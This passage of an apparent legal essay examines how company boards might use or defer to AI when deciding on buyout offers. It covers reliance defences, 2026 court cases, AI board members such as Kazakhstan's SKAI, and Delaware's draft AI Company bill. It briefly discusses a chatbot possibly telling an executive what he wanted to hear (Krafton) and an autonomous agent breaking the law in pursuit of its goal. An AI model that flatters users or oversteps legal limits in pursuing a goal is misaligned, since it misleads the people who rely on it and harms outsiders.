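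Montagnani and Passador start from the EU's AI Act, which does not regulate boards. It places requirements on those who supply and use AI systems, including documentation, risk management and human oversight, and they expect these to change what courts regard as careful conduct. They call the result "AI due care". Directors would need to understand the technology, anticipate its risks and apply rule-of-law principles when they oversee it. Montagnani and Passador present this as a reading of existing duties, not a new duty. They also warn that paperwork could replace thought. A board might keep a complete log of its oversight of an AI system without considering whether to sell the company. Their test leaves a practical gap because it gives judges no standard for how much thinking directors must do themselves before a tool counts as informing them.

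Bell is more concerned with what happens between directors. Good boards argue about the task in front of them, and he worries that confident AI output will discourage argument. A system might break up a consensus around a dominant director, but a new one could form around the system. Vital, the algorithm that could observe but not vote at Deep Knowledge Ventures, shows how this might happen. The firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to make positive investment decisions "without corroboration by Vital". That agreement, which Bell regards as essentially a veto, gave a formally advisory system some of the power to decide.

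### The reliance defence and AI output

Directors could not do their work if they had to verify everything themselves, so the law gives them a reliance defence. It appears in section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law and section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act. Legislators wrote both provisions with human advisers in mind, so AI output meets some of their conditions more easily than others.

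The information must come from a source the statute covers. Section 141(e), as Langenbucher quotes it, covers material that officers, employees, committees or "any other person" present to the company. Section 189 lists employees, professional advisers and experts, other directors and officers, and board committees on which the director did not serve. An AI system is none of these, so a director who acts on a chatbot's answer probably has no protection under either section. Section 141(e) also covers the company's own records, but if every saved AI output counted as a record, the other conditions would have little effect.

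AI output can still reach the board through a person. If the chief financial officer builds a valuation with AI and presents it, the officer is the source. Section 189 covers information "given or prepared by" an employee, which, read literally, could include someone who only forwards what a system produced. A software supplier might also qualify, since a company is a legal person and could count as an expert. But a supplier that licenses a general valuation tool has not given an opinion on a particular deal. The board would have a better argument if the supplier's staff had prepared the valuation and issued it in the firm's name, as an investment bank does with a fairness opinion.

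Directors also need grounds to trust the source. In Delaware, they must reasonably believe that an outside adviser is acting within his or her "professional or expert competence", and the company must have selected the adviser with reasonable care. According to Langenbucher, courts review both points strictly and do not apply the business judgment rule to them. Neither condition applies to the company's own officers and employees. Australian law is stricter, because directors must believe on reasonable grounds that even an employee is reliable and competent in the matter.

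Bell suggests that directors relying on an employee or adviser who used AI may also have to believe that the person is competent to use it responsibly. A finance chief may be good at valuation and still fail to notice that the system has invented one of the comparable deals. Bell thinks boards would be prudent to require management to disclose when it has used AI in a report or recommendation, how it obtained the material and what it did to verify that material. Directors could then base their trust on specific information.

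Section 189 also sets a harder condition, that the director must have made "an independent assessment of the information or advice", taking into account his or her knowledge of the company and the complexity of its structure and operations. Bell asks how anyone could do this when neither the underlying data nor the reasoning is known. The answer depends partly on what the system provides. A score alone, or the words "accept the offer", gives a director nothing to assess, but a director who receives a valuation with its forecasts and comparable deals can compare it with the bank's, check the forecasts against what management said last quarter and ask for the result under worse assumptions.

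Section 141(e) contains no such phrase, but the Van Gorkom court's refusal to protect "blind" reliance supports the same conclusion. A leading German case described by Langenbucher goes further. A company's executive board raised capital using a strategy suggested by a member of its supervisory board, who was a partner in the law firm working on the transaction. The courts later declared the strategy illegal, and the executives argued that they had relied on him and his firm in good faith. The court rejected the defence because directors must check for themselves whether an expert's opinion is plausible, even on a legal question when they are not lawyers. A German board that used an AI adviser would presumably have to check its advice at least as carefully.

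When a director meets every condition, Australian law treats the reliance as reasonable unless the other side proves otherwise, and Delaware law fully protects the director. But the defence covers only reliance on information. Directors who have a sound valuation still have to judge whether to sell now, to this bidder and on these terms.

### Adopting a recommendation and the business judgment rule

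The business judgment rule protects directors who have made a judgment. Australia's version, section 180(2), requires them to act in good faith and for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest, inform themselves to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. On current authority, Australian directors must prove that they met these requirements, unlike directors in Delaware.

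Bell considers it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI recommendation could use the Australian rule. One obstacle is that the rule requires a rational belief. In an earlier case, a judge held that a belief can be rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing, but not if no arguable reasoning process supports it. Andrew Godwin, a company law scholar whom Bell cites, adds that the belief must be the director's own, so good reasoning inside the system would not be enough. Another judge has held that the rule covers only a decision that someone consciously made, and a director who follows a recommendation without thinking about it has arguably not made one.

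Oddly, this means a director with a weak reason for selling may be protected, while one who follows an excellent system without a personal reason may not. Directors might respond that trusting a system with a good record is a reason. A court could well accept that for a valuation, particularly as Australian law does not require the reasoning to be convincing. A court would find it harder to accept for the whole decision, because the system would need a record of judging when boards should sell, and boards rarely find out what would have happened if they had refused.

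In an ordinary cash buyout of a Delaware company, judges normally start by applying enhanced scrutiny to the board's decision, and a board that could only repeat an AI system's conclusion would struggle to satisfy them.

### Three judgments from 2026

Australian and Delaware judges discussed business leaders' use of AI in three judgments in 2026. None of the judgments concerns a board approving a buyout, so they apply to that decision only by analogy.

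In *ASIC v Bekier*, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, sued former directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment over governance failures, money-laundering risks and misleading conduct involving major banks. On 5 March 2026 the Federal Court found that former chief executive Matt Bekier and another senior executive had breached their duty of care and diligence, according to the Crown Solicitor's Office's *Legal alert*. Justice Michael Lee later banned Bekier from managing companies for six years and ordered him to pay A$700,000, Lawyers Weekly reported.

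ASIC lost against the non-executive directors. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that these directors were entitled to rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to raise serious risks, but neither did. Some of the relevant information was in the board papers, but management had sometimes buried it in appendices or understated it.

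The volume of those papers led Lee to discuss AI. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian directors' institute (AICD), quotes him as saying that what used to be a modest bundle had become "an electronic publishing project". Lee thought it would be "jejune" to deny that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. He wanted boards to control the practice through formal policies and be open about it, and he said that ethical reasoning and judgment rest with "directors, not machines". Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, describe the case as the first in Australia to deal with AI in a board setting. The outcome did not depend on anyone's use of AI, so Lee's remarks are only guidance. The law firm Maddocks points out that no specific legal rules yet govern a director who reads an AI summary that omits or distorts something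 important.

AI summaries could change the outcome on similar facts. The non-executives succeeded partly because nothing had alerted them to a problem. A system that read every appendix might have flagged the warnings, and a director who saw the flag would have had a duty to inquire. Lee also said that non-executives cannot rely on management's advice in place of their own attention to an important matter that falls specifically to the board. The sale of the company is plainly such a matter, so directors who read only a summary of the merger agreement would be in a weak position.

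**WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber** involved Lanmar, an Australian defence consultancy with about 40 employees and three directors. Each director controlled one of its three equal shareholders. Cole and Cooper, in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, recount how two of the directors, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, became dissatisfied with the third, Drew Landes, in early 2025 and asked ChatGPT what to do. It produced a document called "HR problem resolution", which treated Landes as an employee. Some of the steps in it, such as diverting business to companies in which Landes had no part, could have breached the two men's own duties.

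Landes told the two directors in writing that he was a director, not an employee, but they carried on, according to The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*. Over several months they shut him out of the finances, a major tender and meetings about the company's future. On 10 July 2026 the New South Wales Supreme Court held that this was oppressive, meaning commercially unfair to a shareholder, because they had not offered him a reasonable way to withdraw his capital. Justice Ashley Black found that ChatGPT had not been "a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian company law and noted that the two directors had taken no legal advice.

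The judge accepted that the two men may well have genuinely believed that Landes was underperforming. But they mistakenly took the wrong area of law from a general chatbot and kept to it after the person affected had corrected them. Human experts also did badly. Both sides commissioned share valuations, and the judge rejected both, partly because the forecasts were unclear and the reports did not deal properly with Lanmar's reliance on one defence contract. Without a usable valuation, he could not order the other shareholders to buy Landes's side out, so he appointed a receiver to sell all the company's shares.

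In the Delaware case *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) examines a buyer's conduct after an acquisition. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million plus an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's later results. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so the earnout would reach its maximum at about $150 million of revenue. The contract left operational control with the two founders and the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, and let Krafton dismiss them only for cause.

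In May 2025 Krafton's staff projected that the studio's next game, Subnautica 2, would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million in the base case. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover". On 2 June a colleague warned him that dismissing the three men for cause would probably not remove the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

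He kept asking, and ChatGPT eventually produced a strategy for use if the two sides reached no deal. It included presenting the dispute as being about quality and fans' trust, locking down the studio's rights to publish on the online store Steam, and preparing material for a legal defence. Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month and dismissed all three men on 1 July, saying they intended to release the game too early. It later gave other reasons, which the court found to be pretexts.

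On 16 March 2026 Will held that Krafton had breached the purchase agreement. The court reinstated Gill, extended the earnout period by the length of his absence and left damages for later. The parties then settled. According to Wilson's *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, Gill stepped down again and the game's developers were to receive larger bonuses. *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (Holt, 2026) reported his departure on 1 July 2026.

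Bell quotes a law firm's suggestion that the episode may illustrate AI models' tendency to agree too readily with users. That is possible, but ChatGPT's first answer was sound and matched the colleague's warning. The case is better evidence that sound advice does little for someone who intends to ignore it. Kim already wanted a way out, and he admitted at trial to deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, so it is hard to know how far he steered the later answers.

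The surviving ChatGPT material became evidence against Krafton. Bell expects regulators and opposing lawyers to seek directors' AI queries more often and use them in cross-examination. A board that had questioned its AI adviser closely about an offer might welcome that, since the record would show the directors doing their job.

### How boards use AI now

Surveys show wide use of AI among business leaders but reveal little about buyout decisions. In a March 2025 survey by the UK's Institute of Directors, which Bell cites, 62.5% of business leaders used AI in their work, about half of them only sometimes. A quarter named the lack of an internal AI policy, strategy or data framework among the biggest barriers or concerns. The accounting firm PwC surveyed 638 US directors the same year, and 35% said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight roles. That wording could include boards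 that supervise the company's AI without using any themselves. Of the directors surveyed, 38% thought their boards received too little education on AI. Use has probably grown since, but disclosure was still patchy in April 2026, when Bell's researchers examined the public reports of the 21 largest listed Australian companies.

Vendors now sell AI tools for boards. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group announced it had deployed a boardroom tool from the UK vendor Board Intelligence. The tool mainly helps executives prepare for meetings, though Lloyds may also use it to review confidential papers, check decisions for bias and assess the performance of executives and employees. Around the same time, the board software vendor Diligent introduced an "AI Board Member", which it says can analyze past and current board papers, help directors work through scenarios and identify risks before and during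 meetings. Nasdaq and Govenda offer similar tools. All of these tools advise rather than decide, and the vendors' descriptions are not evidence that boards make better decisions with them.

A board could also ask a system to argue against a deal. According to Bell, directors already use AI to test strategy for weaknesses. As early as 2018, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that at weekly staff meetings he asked an AI system called Einstein for its assessment after everyone else had spoken. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, has described directors bringing into meetings AI that could almost interrupt to disagree or to warn them that they were falling into a trap.

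An objection of that kind could have helped the Trans Union directors, none of whom asked where the $55 came from. But Bell reads Begg's description as acknowledging that the technology may stifle or direct discussion. Much would depend on how the board used it. Directors have more to discuss if they ask for the best case against an offer and then answer it themselves, but less if they treat the system's objection as settling the matter.

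### A duty to consult AI

Some scholars think boards may eventually have to use AI. Delaware directors must inform themselves of the material facts that are reasonably available before they decide, and technology changes what is reasonably available. Patrick O'Malley, quoted by Bell, expects courts to ask whether directors used every AI tool that might have added value, for example in determining the true worth of an acquisition target. Florian Möslein suggests that the duty to act on an informed basis may become a duty to obtain AI predictions. Godwin claims only that using AI to assist is likely to help directors show that their belief was rational. Langenbucher notes that AI forecasting may become standard in the market, which would make a board that ignored it look careless.

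The argument is strongest when the check is quick and the possible mistake is serious. If a system can find in minutes that a merger agreement stops the company from seeking other bids, directors who sign without using the system will have trouble explaining why they didn't use it.

Bell thinks a duty to search all the digital information AI can reach may well be too prescriptive. Boards often work under time pressure, and they have to ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide. Delaware precedent gives him some support. In RJR Nabisco (1989), Chancellor Allen said that how much information to gather is itself a business judgment, which courts are poorly equipped to make. Yet AI analysis could become routine without such a duty, as fairness opinions did. Van Gorkom did not require fairness opinions, but boards made them routine because having one is safer than explaining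 its absence.

A more serious objection is that a duty to consult AI would push directors towards deferring to it. If a court could fault them for not asking the system, they would have even more to fear from rejecting its answer. Directors who followed the recommendation could cite it in their defence, while those who overruled it would have to justify themselves, perhaps to a judge who already knew that the deal had gone badly. Cautious directors would comply, and the AI would in practice make the decision. Bell believes that confident AI output already encourages over-reliance, and experiments on whether people correct AI can test this claim.

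The objection applies more strongly to some versions of the duty than to others. The UK's Takeover Code, for example, requires boards to take advice on an offer but not to follow it. A duty to have AI check the contract, or show how the valuation changes under different assumptions, would give directors information without recommending a decision. The pressure to defer would come mainly from a duty to obtain the system's recommendation on the sale itself.

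## The view that AI should be allowed to decide

Supporters want the law to let companies leave decisions on buyout offers to AI systems. They usually want this to be optional, so shareholders who preferred human directors could keep them. They begin their case by pointing to what human boards do badly.

### The weaknesses of human boards

Outside directors work part-time, and most have other jobs. When an offer arrives, they may have only days to understand a business that its managers have run for years. Even Trans Union's experienced outside directors approved its sale in two hours. Before the first meeting, an AI system could read every contract and board paper the company holds.

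Directors also depend on the managers they supervise for most of their information. Van Gorkom did not tell his board that he had proposed the $55 price himself. At Star Entertainment, the non-executive directors escaped liability although some of the warnings were in the appendices to their board papers. That was fair to the directors but did not help the shareholders, who had elected them to notice such warnings. A system that could read the company's records directly would depend less on what managers chose to pass on, although managers might still control which records it could access.

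Directors and managers can also have conflicts of interest. A buyout usually ends the outside directors' fees, while senior managers may receive a payoff or a job with the buyer. The directors therefore have a reason to resist a good offer, and the managers may have a reason to support a poor one. Special committees remove the most obvious conflicts, but their members often know the managers well and may owe them their seats. An AI system has no such financial interests or friendships, though whoever sets it up may.

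Supporters can add that an AI system is easier to test than a board. An auditor could give a system the same offer with and without the bidder's name to see whether the name affected its decision, and repeat the test a thousand times before any company relied on the system. A board cannot be tested this way, and human directors face no comparable examination. Delaware law requires directors to be human but leaves their other qualifications to the company's charter or by-laws. It would therefore allow a person who cannot read a balance sheet to serve as a director, but not an AI system that had outperformed every investment bank.

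Most of these complaints are as much reasons to let AI advise the board as to let it decide. A system that reads the appendices makes the board better informed whether or not it has a vote. To justify letting AI decide, supporters also have to show that well-advised directors would still decide badly. Their best evidence is conflicts of interest, because a conflicted director may be well informed but unwilling to act on the information. Krafton's chief executive similarly ignored sound advice.

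### Four ways to replace human directors

In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), the law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed that companies replace individual directors with a professional firm, hired much as they hire an auditor. The firm would assign its own staff and specialists to the board's work. Because it would serve many companies, investors could compare its record with its rivals', and it would have a reputation and assets to lose if it did badly. Delaware would have to drop its rule that directors must be natural persons. Some jurisdictions already let legal entities serve as directors, including the Astana International Financial Centre, a special legal zone in Kazakhstan (Ospanov, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, 2025).

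Bainbridge and Henderson's proposal would allow for AI, though they were not writing about it. If a board firm received a buyout offer, its staff might study the offer themselves or do little more than run an AI system and sign the result. Either way, the firm would legally have made the decision, and shareholders would know whom to sue.

Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), reviewed in Heminway's *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), builds on that work and proposes giving AI systems some of the board seats that independent directors now hold. Li argues that human-only boards suffer from uncertain independence, uneven quality and agency costs, the losses to owners when managers serve themselves. An AI director would learn from past decisions and have a role "between a human fiduciary and a tool". AI directors would always be a minority on the board. Legislation would set a minimum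 number of human directors, fix the AI directors' terms and voting rights, and let shareholders sue them.

Li also adapts the two fiduciary duties. Li would judge the duty of care by the quality of the training data, the care taken by the people who enter it, and whether the system's output meets the standards that already apply to directors. For the duty of loyalty, Li wants impartial programmers, data from a wide range of sources, and protection for the company's confidential information. The article also answers objections, including hidden bias, opaque reasoning, the loss of human moral judgment, and the risk that human directors will give the AI's view too much weight.

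AI directors can decide a vote even when they hold a minority of the seats. Suppose a board has seven human directors and two AI directors, and the humans reject an offer by four votes to three. If both AI directors vote to accept, the company is sold by five votes to four. If both run on the same underlying model, they will probably vote alike, so one model in effect has two votes. Training a system on past decisions is also a problem, because the records show what boards did with offers but seldom whether they were right. Nobody knows what a company would have been worth if its board had decided the other way.

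Heminway finds the article valuable but is not persuaded to suggest an AI colleague to the boards Heminway serves on or advises, because too many questions remain open. Heminway ends the review with a harder question for opponents of the idea, asking how different Li's proposal is from directors' current reliance on public AI tools that nobody built for boardrooms. The legal difference is clear, because a tool has no vote, but the practical difference may be small if directors usually follow the tool. Li's version would at least come with rules on training, terms and lawsuits.

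Martin Petrin went further in *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), predicting that software would eventually replace the whole board. Companies have boards of several people partly because no single person has all the knowledge the job requires. Petrin argued that one program could combine the roles and contributions of all the directors, and called the result a "fused board". The division between the board and the managers below it could then disappear too, leaving one system to run the company.

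Delaware relies on special committees of disinterested directors to handle conflicted buyouts. A fused board could not form one because it would be a single program with no separate members. If the controlling shareholder had chosen the program, the conflict would affect the entire board, and the law would need a substitute for the committee, such as a second system chosen by the minority shareholders.

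In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller suggest that AI will first fully replace human managers in "self-driving subsidiaries", companies within a larger group that perform a narrow function. People would set the subsidiary's goal and an algorithm would pursue it. Traditional company law deals mainly with managers who enrich themselves. In a company without human managers, Armour and Eidenmüller think the greater danger is an algorithm that breaks the law or harms outsiders in pursuit of its goal, so regulators would have to pay more attention to the goals that companies set. They are forecasting this change more than recommending it. In a passage that Bell quotes, they also expected AI to make life harder for human directors in the meantime, because "oversight challenges" and liability risks at the top of companies would rise.

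An AI system's goal matters in a buyout. Two equally capable systems could give opposite answers to the same offer if one had to maximize what shareholders receive this year and the other the company's value over ten years. Whoever wrote the goal would settle much of the question before any bidder appeared. A human board also has to choose between such goals, but it can do so after seeing the offer.

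### AI systems on real boards

Companies that give AI systems a role on the board have usually not given them a vote. Vital, at Deep Knowledge Ventures in 2014, could only observe. In 2024 International Holding Company, a large listed investment company in Abu Dhabi, created the post of AI observer for Aiden Insight, a system built by the local technology firm G42. According to Ospanov, Aiden follows the board's discussion live, picks out themes and offers analysis and recommendations. This makes it an AI adviser, though an unusually prominent one. Both announcements brought the companies publicity without changing who makes their decisions.

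*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports less visible experiments. In it, Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers says he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, though this remains "very uncommon". Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, says some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, normally the chair's job. Neither names a board, so outsiders cannot check how much the AI's view counted. A board that lets an AI system settle a tie has in substance let it decide, even if the minutes record only human votes.

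The best-documented case is in Kazakhstan. Samruk-Kazyna, the national wealth fund, managed about $88 billion in state assets at the end of 2025, including oil, uranium, railway and power companies. On 26 September 2025 the Kazakh government, the fund's only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI to the board. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The system uses a Kazakh language model and runs on a domestic supercomputer, so the fund's data stays in the country. It analyzes regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008.

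SKAI first took part in a board meeting on 17 October 2025, which the prime minister chaired, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The agenda covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. Birchall reports that the chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, lists SKAI as attending six of the seven board meetings held after its election. The attendance table does not record votes, so it is not evidence of whether SKAI ever disagreed with the human directors or changed a result.

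SKAI's vote could in principle affect deals much like buyouts. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, explains that the fund's board decides on buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies, and on the terms on which group companies sell shares to the public. At the end of 2025 the board chose how to transfer a stake in a large industrial enterprise to the market. The annual report does not describe SKAI's part in that decision.

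Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, according to Birchall. The likely ground is Article 54(1) of the law on joint stock companies, which Ospanov quotes as allowing only "a natural person" to be a director. The fund defended itself in a letter to an association of minority shareholders, citing a provision of the special law governing the fund that has the sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov is not convinced, because that provision covers who elects the directors, not who may be one. The fund's reading would also raise the question of whether the government could elect a company to the board, which ordinary Kazakh law does not allow.

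Another problem is that Kazakh directors may not delegate their functions, yet people have to upload SKAI's papers, set up its participation and, presumably, sign its ballot when the board votes without meeting. Judging by the fund's figures, SKAI has taken part in at least one such absentee vote, since it attended six board meetings in 2025 and only five of that year's 21 took place in person. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to get written promises of compensation in case a court overturns a decision in which SKAI took part. The risk may be modest, since the law lets only shareholders and certain directors challenge a board decision, and the fund's one shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI.

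The fund now describes SKAI's position more cautiously. The *Board of Directors* section of Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 sustainability report lists SKAI as one of eight board members but not as one of the four independent directors. In 2026 the fund's railway company prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong, and the *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* section of its draft listing document calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". Birchall cited that filing in November 2026 as evidence that SKAI was still on the board.

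The fund's leadership has changed since then. On 11 November anti-corruption officers detained the chief executive who had introduced SKAI, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reported that the fund had a new head by 1 December, when Kazakhstan's president also called for major reform. The pilot's future may depend on what that reform involves.

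### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

A draft Delaware bill dated 2 June 2026 would create a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). It would have no board, and an AI agent would manage it. The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on them to reach predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention".

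The draft removes the natural-person problem by defining "person" to include an AI agent wherever it refers to the manager. The agent runs the business and must document each of its actions in a signed record. If an AIC loses its agent, its owner has 30 days to appoint another and must manage the company personally in the meantime.

Each AIC has one owner, called the member, which can be a human or a Delaware company, partnership or trust, but not another AIC. The member supplies the capital, may change the agent's abilities and training, and can dissolve the company at any time. In return, the member gets limited liability, except in cases such as fraud. The member must also file a statement of purpose that describes the business in reasonable detail, and the AIC has power to act only within that purpose, which can be any lawful one except banking.

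At first AICs could exist only in a supervised trial, or regulatory sandbox. A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide which applicants to admit and could exempt them from particular state rules if the responsible agency agreed. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the officials in charge could halt it early and order the AIC dissolved. The draft lets only organizations apply during the trial. An AIC could test its business only on other organizations, after telling them that the test is temporary and that the state does not endorse it. The whole act would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it.

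In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the bill on the grounds that AI agents can already trade on their own and a ban would not stop them. They expect this activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court if US law gives the agents no legal status. They argue that a company with a name, capital and records would give anyone it harmed a defendant to sue. They add that the modern corporation was also controversial when it was new.

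The bill's most prominent advocates both have an interest in the outcome. Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for industry's use of AICs. As Delaware's secretary of state, Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee and appoint two of its members. At a meeting in June, she described a successful new type of company as "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported. Company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. These interests do not make the argument wrong, but they mean that neither advocate is a neutral judge of whether Delaware needs the bill.

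Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business anyway, so the law should be able to hold someone responsible. Unlike the case against human boards, their argument does not claim that an AI agent would run a company better than people would. Their reasoning is weaker for buyouts. An AI agent can place an order or pay a supplier whether or not a statute covers it, but it cannot complete a Delaware merger without a board resolution, so there is no unregulated trade in merger approvals for the state to bring under control.

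On 19 November 2026, the draft still had no sponsor to introduce it, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). The legislature returns in January 2027, as Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026) notes, and the bill would need three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees. Quinn points out that many of the records companies submit during the trial would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report, but outside researchers might be unable to check its conclusions against those records.

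### How the draft would apply to a buyout

A buyer could acquire an AIC by acquiring the member's interest. Under section 81-502, the member must transfer the whole interest at once, to someone eligible to be a member. The operating agreement (the AIC's internal rulebook) and the certificate on file with the state must both change to admit the new member. Section 81-111 generally requires the member to sign such filings, personally or through an authorized agent. A transfer that breaks these rules is void. The AI agent might recommend or even negotiate a price, but the member appears to keep the decision to sell.

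The draft does not mention mergers, so it has no procedure for an AIC to merge with another company and no rule on who would approve the merger. However, its principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that "anything that a company can do, the AIC can do".

The draft is less clear about a sale of assets. The agent manages the AIC's business, and nothing in the draft reserves the decision to sell all the assets for the member. An AI agent might therefore sell the entire business and leave the member owning a company that holds only cash, which would have much the same economic effect as a buyout. The statement of purpose offers some protection, since selling the whole business would be hard to justify under a purpose such as running an online shop. The member could also require its consent to large sales in the operating agreement, which the agent has to follow. However,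 this is not certain to work, because the draft forbids the operating agreement to vary the section that gives the agent its powers.

An AIC could also be the buyer. Its agent could decide to bid for another company if the statement of purpose allowed it, but the target's directors would still have to decide whether to accept. During the trial, the AIC probably could not make a tender offer to ordinary shareholders, because it could test its business only on organizations.

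Buyouts of listed companies are difficult because a few directors decide for thousands of shareholders, who cannot bargain for themselves and may have interests that differ from a controlling owner's. An AIC has no such shareholders. The usual fiduciary duties are even reversed, since section 81-405 makes the member owe duties of care and loyalty to the company, while the draft states no equivalent duties for the AI manager. Samruk-Kazyna also has a single owner. International Holding Company is listed and has outside shareholders, but it gave Aiden no vote.

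Section 271 of the Delaware Code would probably prevent a listed Delaware corporation from avoiding a shareholder vote by becoming the member of an AIC, moving its business there and letting an AI agent sell the business. The section requires a board resolution and a shareholder vote before a corporation sells all or substantially all of its assets, and it counts the assets of wholly owned and controlled subsidiaries as the parent's own. A lawyer might argue that the parent does not control a subsidiary managed by an AI agent. But the parent would choose the agent and could retrain it or dissolve the subsidiary, so a court would probably still require the human directors and the shareholders to approve the sale.

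## Whether an AI system can judge an offer as well as a board

Suppose a company has no debt and 50 million shares, which trade at $27. It expects $100 million of free cash flow next year (the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment). A bidder offers $35 a share in cash, about 30% above the market price, for a total of $1.75 billion. Whether an AI system could judge this offer as well as the directors depends on what judging it involves.

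### The arithmetic of a $35 offer

A common way to value a company is to treat it as a stream of cash that grows at a constant rate forever. Its value is next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. The discount rate is the annual return investors require for bearing the company's risk.

| Discount rate | Growth rate | Value of the company | Value per share |
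|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3% | $1.67 billion | $33.33 |
| 8% | 3% | $2.00 billion | $40.00 |
| 9% | 2% | $1.43 billion | $28.57 |

On the first set of assumptions, the estimated value is $33.33, so the $35 offer is slightly generous. If investors require a return one percentage point lower, the offer is $5 too low, and if growth is one point slower, it is more than $6 above what the company is worth. The offer exceeds the estimated value only if the required return is more than about 5.7 points above the growth rate. A banker who reported the whole range from $28.57 to $40 could honestly call $35 fair, and could equally call $30 fair. Errors in the cash flow forecast matter less, but a forecast only 5% higher would raise the first estimate to $35.

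The directors also have to consider what happens if they refuse the $35 offer. Suppose a rival may pay $42, and the shares otherwise go back to $27. If the probability that the rival appears is p, refusing is worth 42p + 27(1 − p) on average, which exceeds $35 only when p is above 8/15, or about 53%. If the rival's money would arrive a year later than the first bidder's, a 9% discount rate reduces the $42 to about $38.53 and raises the required probability to about 69%.

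Such chances are hard to estimate, but past deals offer a starting point. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,648 takeovers of listed companies from 2022 to 2025, excluding small ones. About 84% closed on the announced terms, and only 2.7% drew a higher bid. Boards had already accepted these deals, often on terms that discourage rivals, so a company that has just refused an offer may have a better chance of a higher bid. Still, a director who puts that chance above 53% should have a particular rival in mind.

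The $27 is also an assumption. Malmendier, Opp and Saidi (2016), in *Target Revaluation after Failed Takeover Attempts*, studied bids that failed between 1980 and 2008. On average, targets of failed cash bids ended up worth about 15% more than before the announcement, while targets of bids paid in shares fell back to their earlier value. If the shares in the example followed the average for cash bids, they would settle near $31, and a 36% chance of a rival would be enough to justify refusing the offer.

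### Predictions and choices of ends

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat AI as an improvement in prediction. They use "judgment" to mean determining payoffs, that is, working out how good or bad each outcome would be. A companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), adds that people exercise judgment when nobody can describe the objective in code.

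Judging the offer in the example requires predicting next year's cash flow, the rival's chances and the share price after a refusal, and later events can show how accurate those predictions were. It also requires deciding how much risk to take, how long to wait and whose interests to serve. These are choices about goals, and nothing that happens later can show that a board chose the wrong ones.

Suppose everyone agrees that the rival's chance is 60%. Refusing the offer is then worth $36 on average, while accepting it brings a certain $35. A pension fund with hundreds of holdings would probably take the gamble. A retired employee with most of their savings in the company might not, because there is a 40% chance that the shares would drop to $27. A more accurate forecast would not settle which of the two the directors should favour.

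The time horizon has an even larger effect. For a shareholder who must sell soon, an unsold share is worth its market price of $27, so refusing makes sense only if the rival's chance exceeds 53%. A shareholder who can hold for decades and believes the first valuation can treat an unsold share as worth $33.33, so a 19% chance is enough. Even a system with perfect forecasts would need someone to specify which shareholder it was working for.

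The law determines part of this choice. In a cash sale, Delaware law requires directors to get shareholders the best value, so they cannot accept less in order to save jobs. Some other US states let directors also weigh the effects on employees and local communities. Neither approach specifies how much risk the shareholders should bear.

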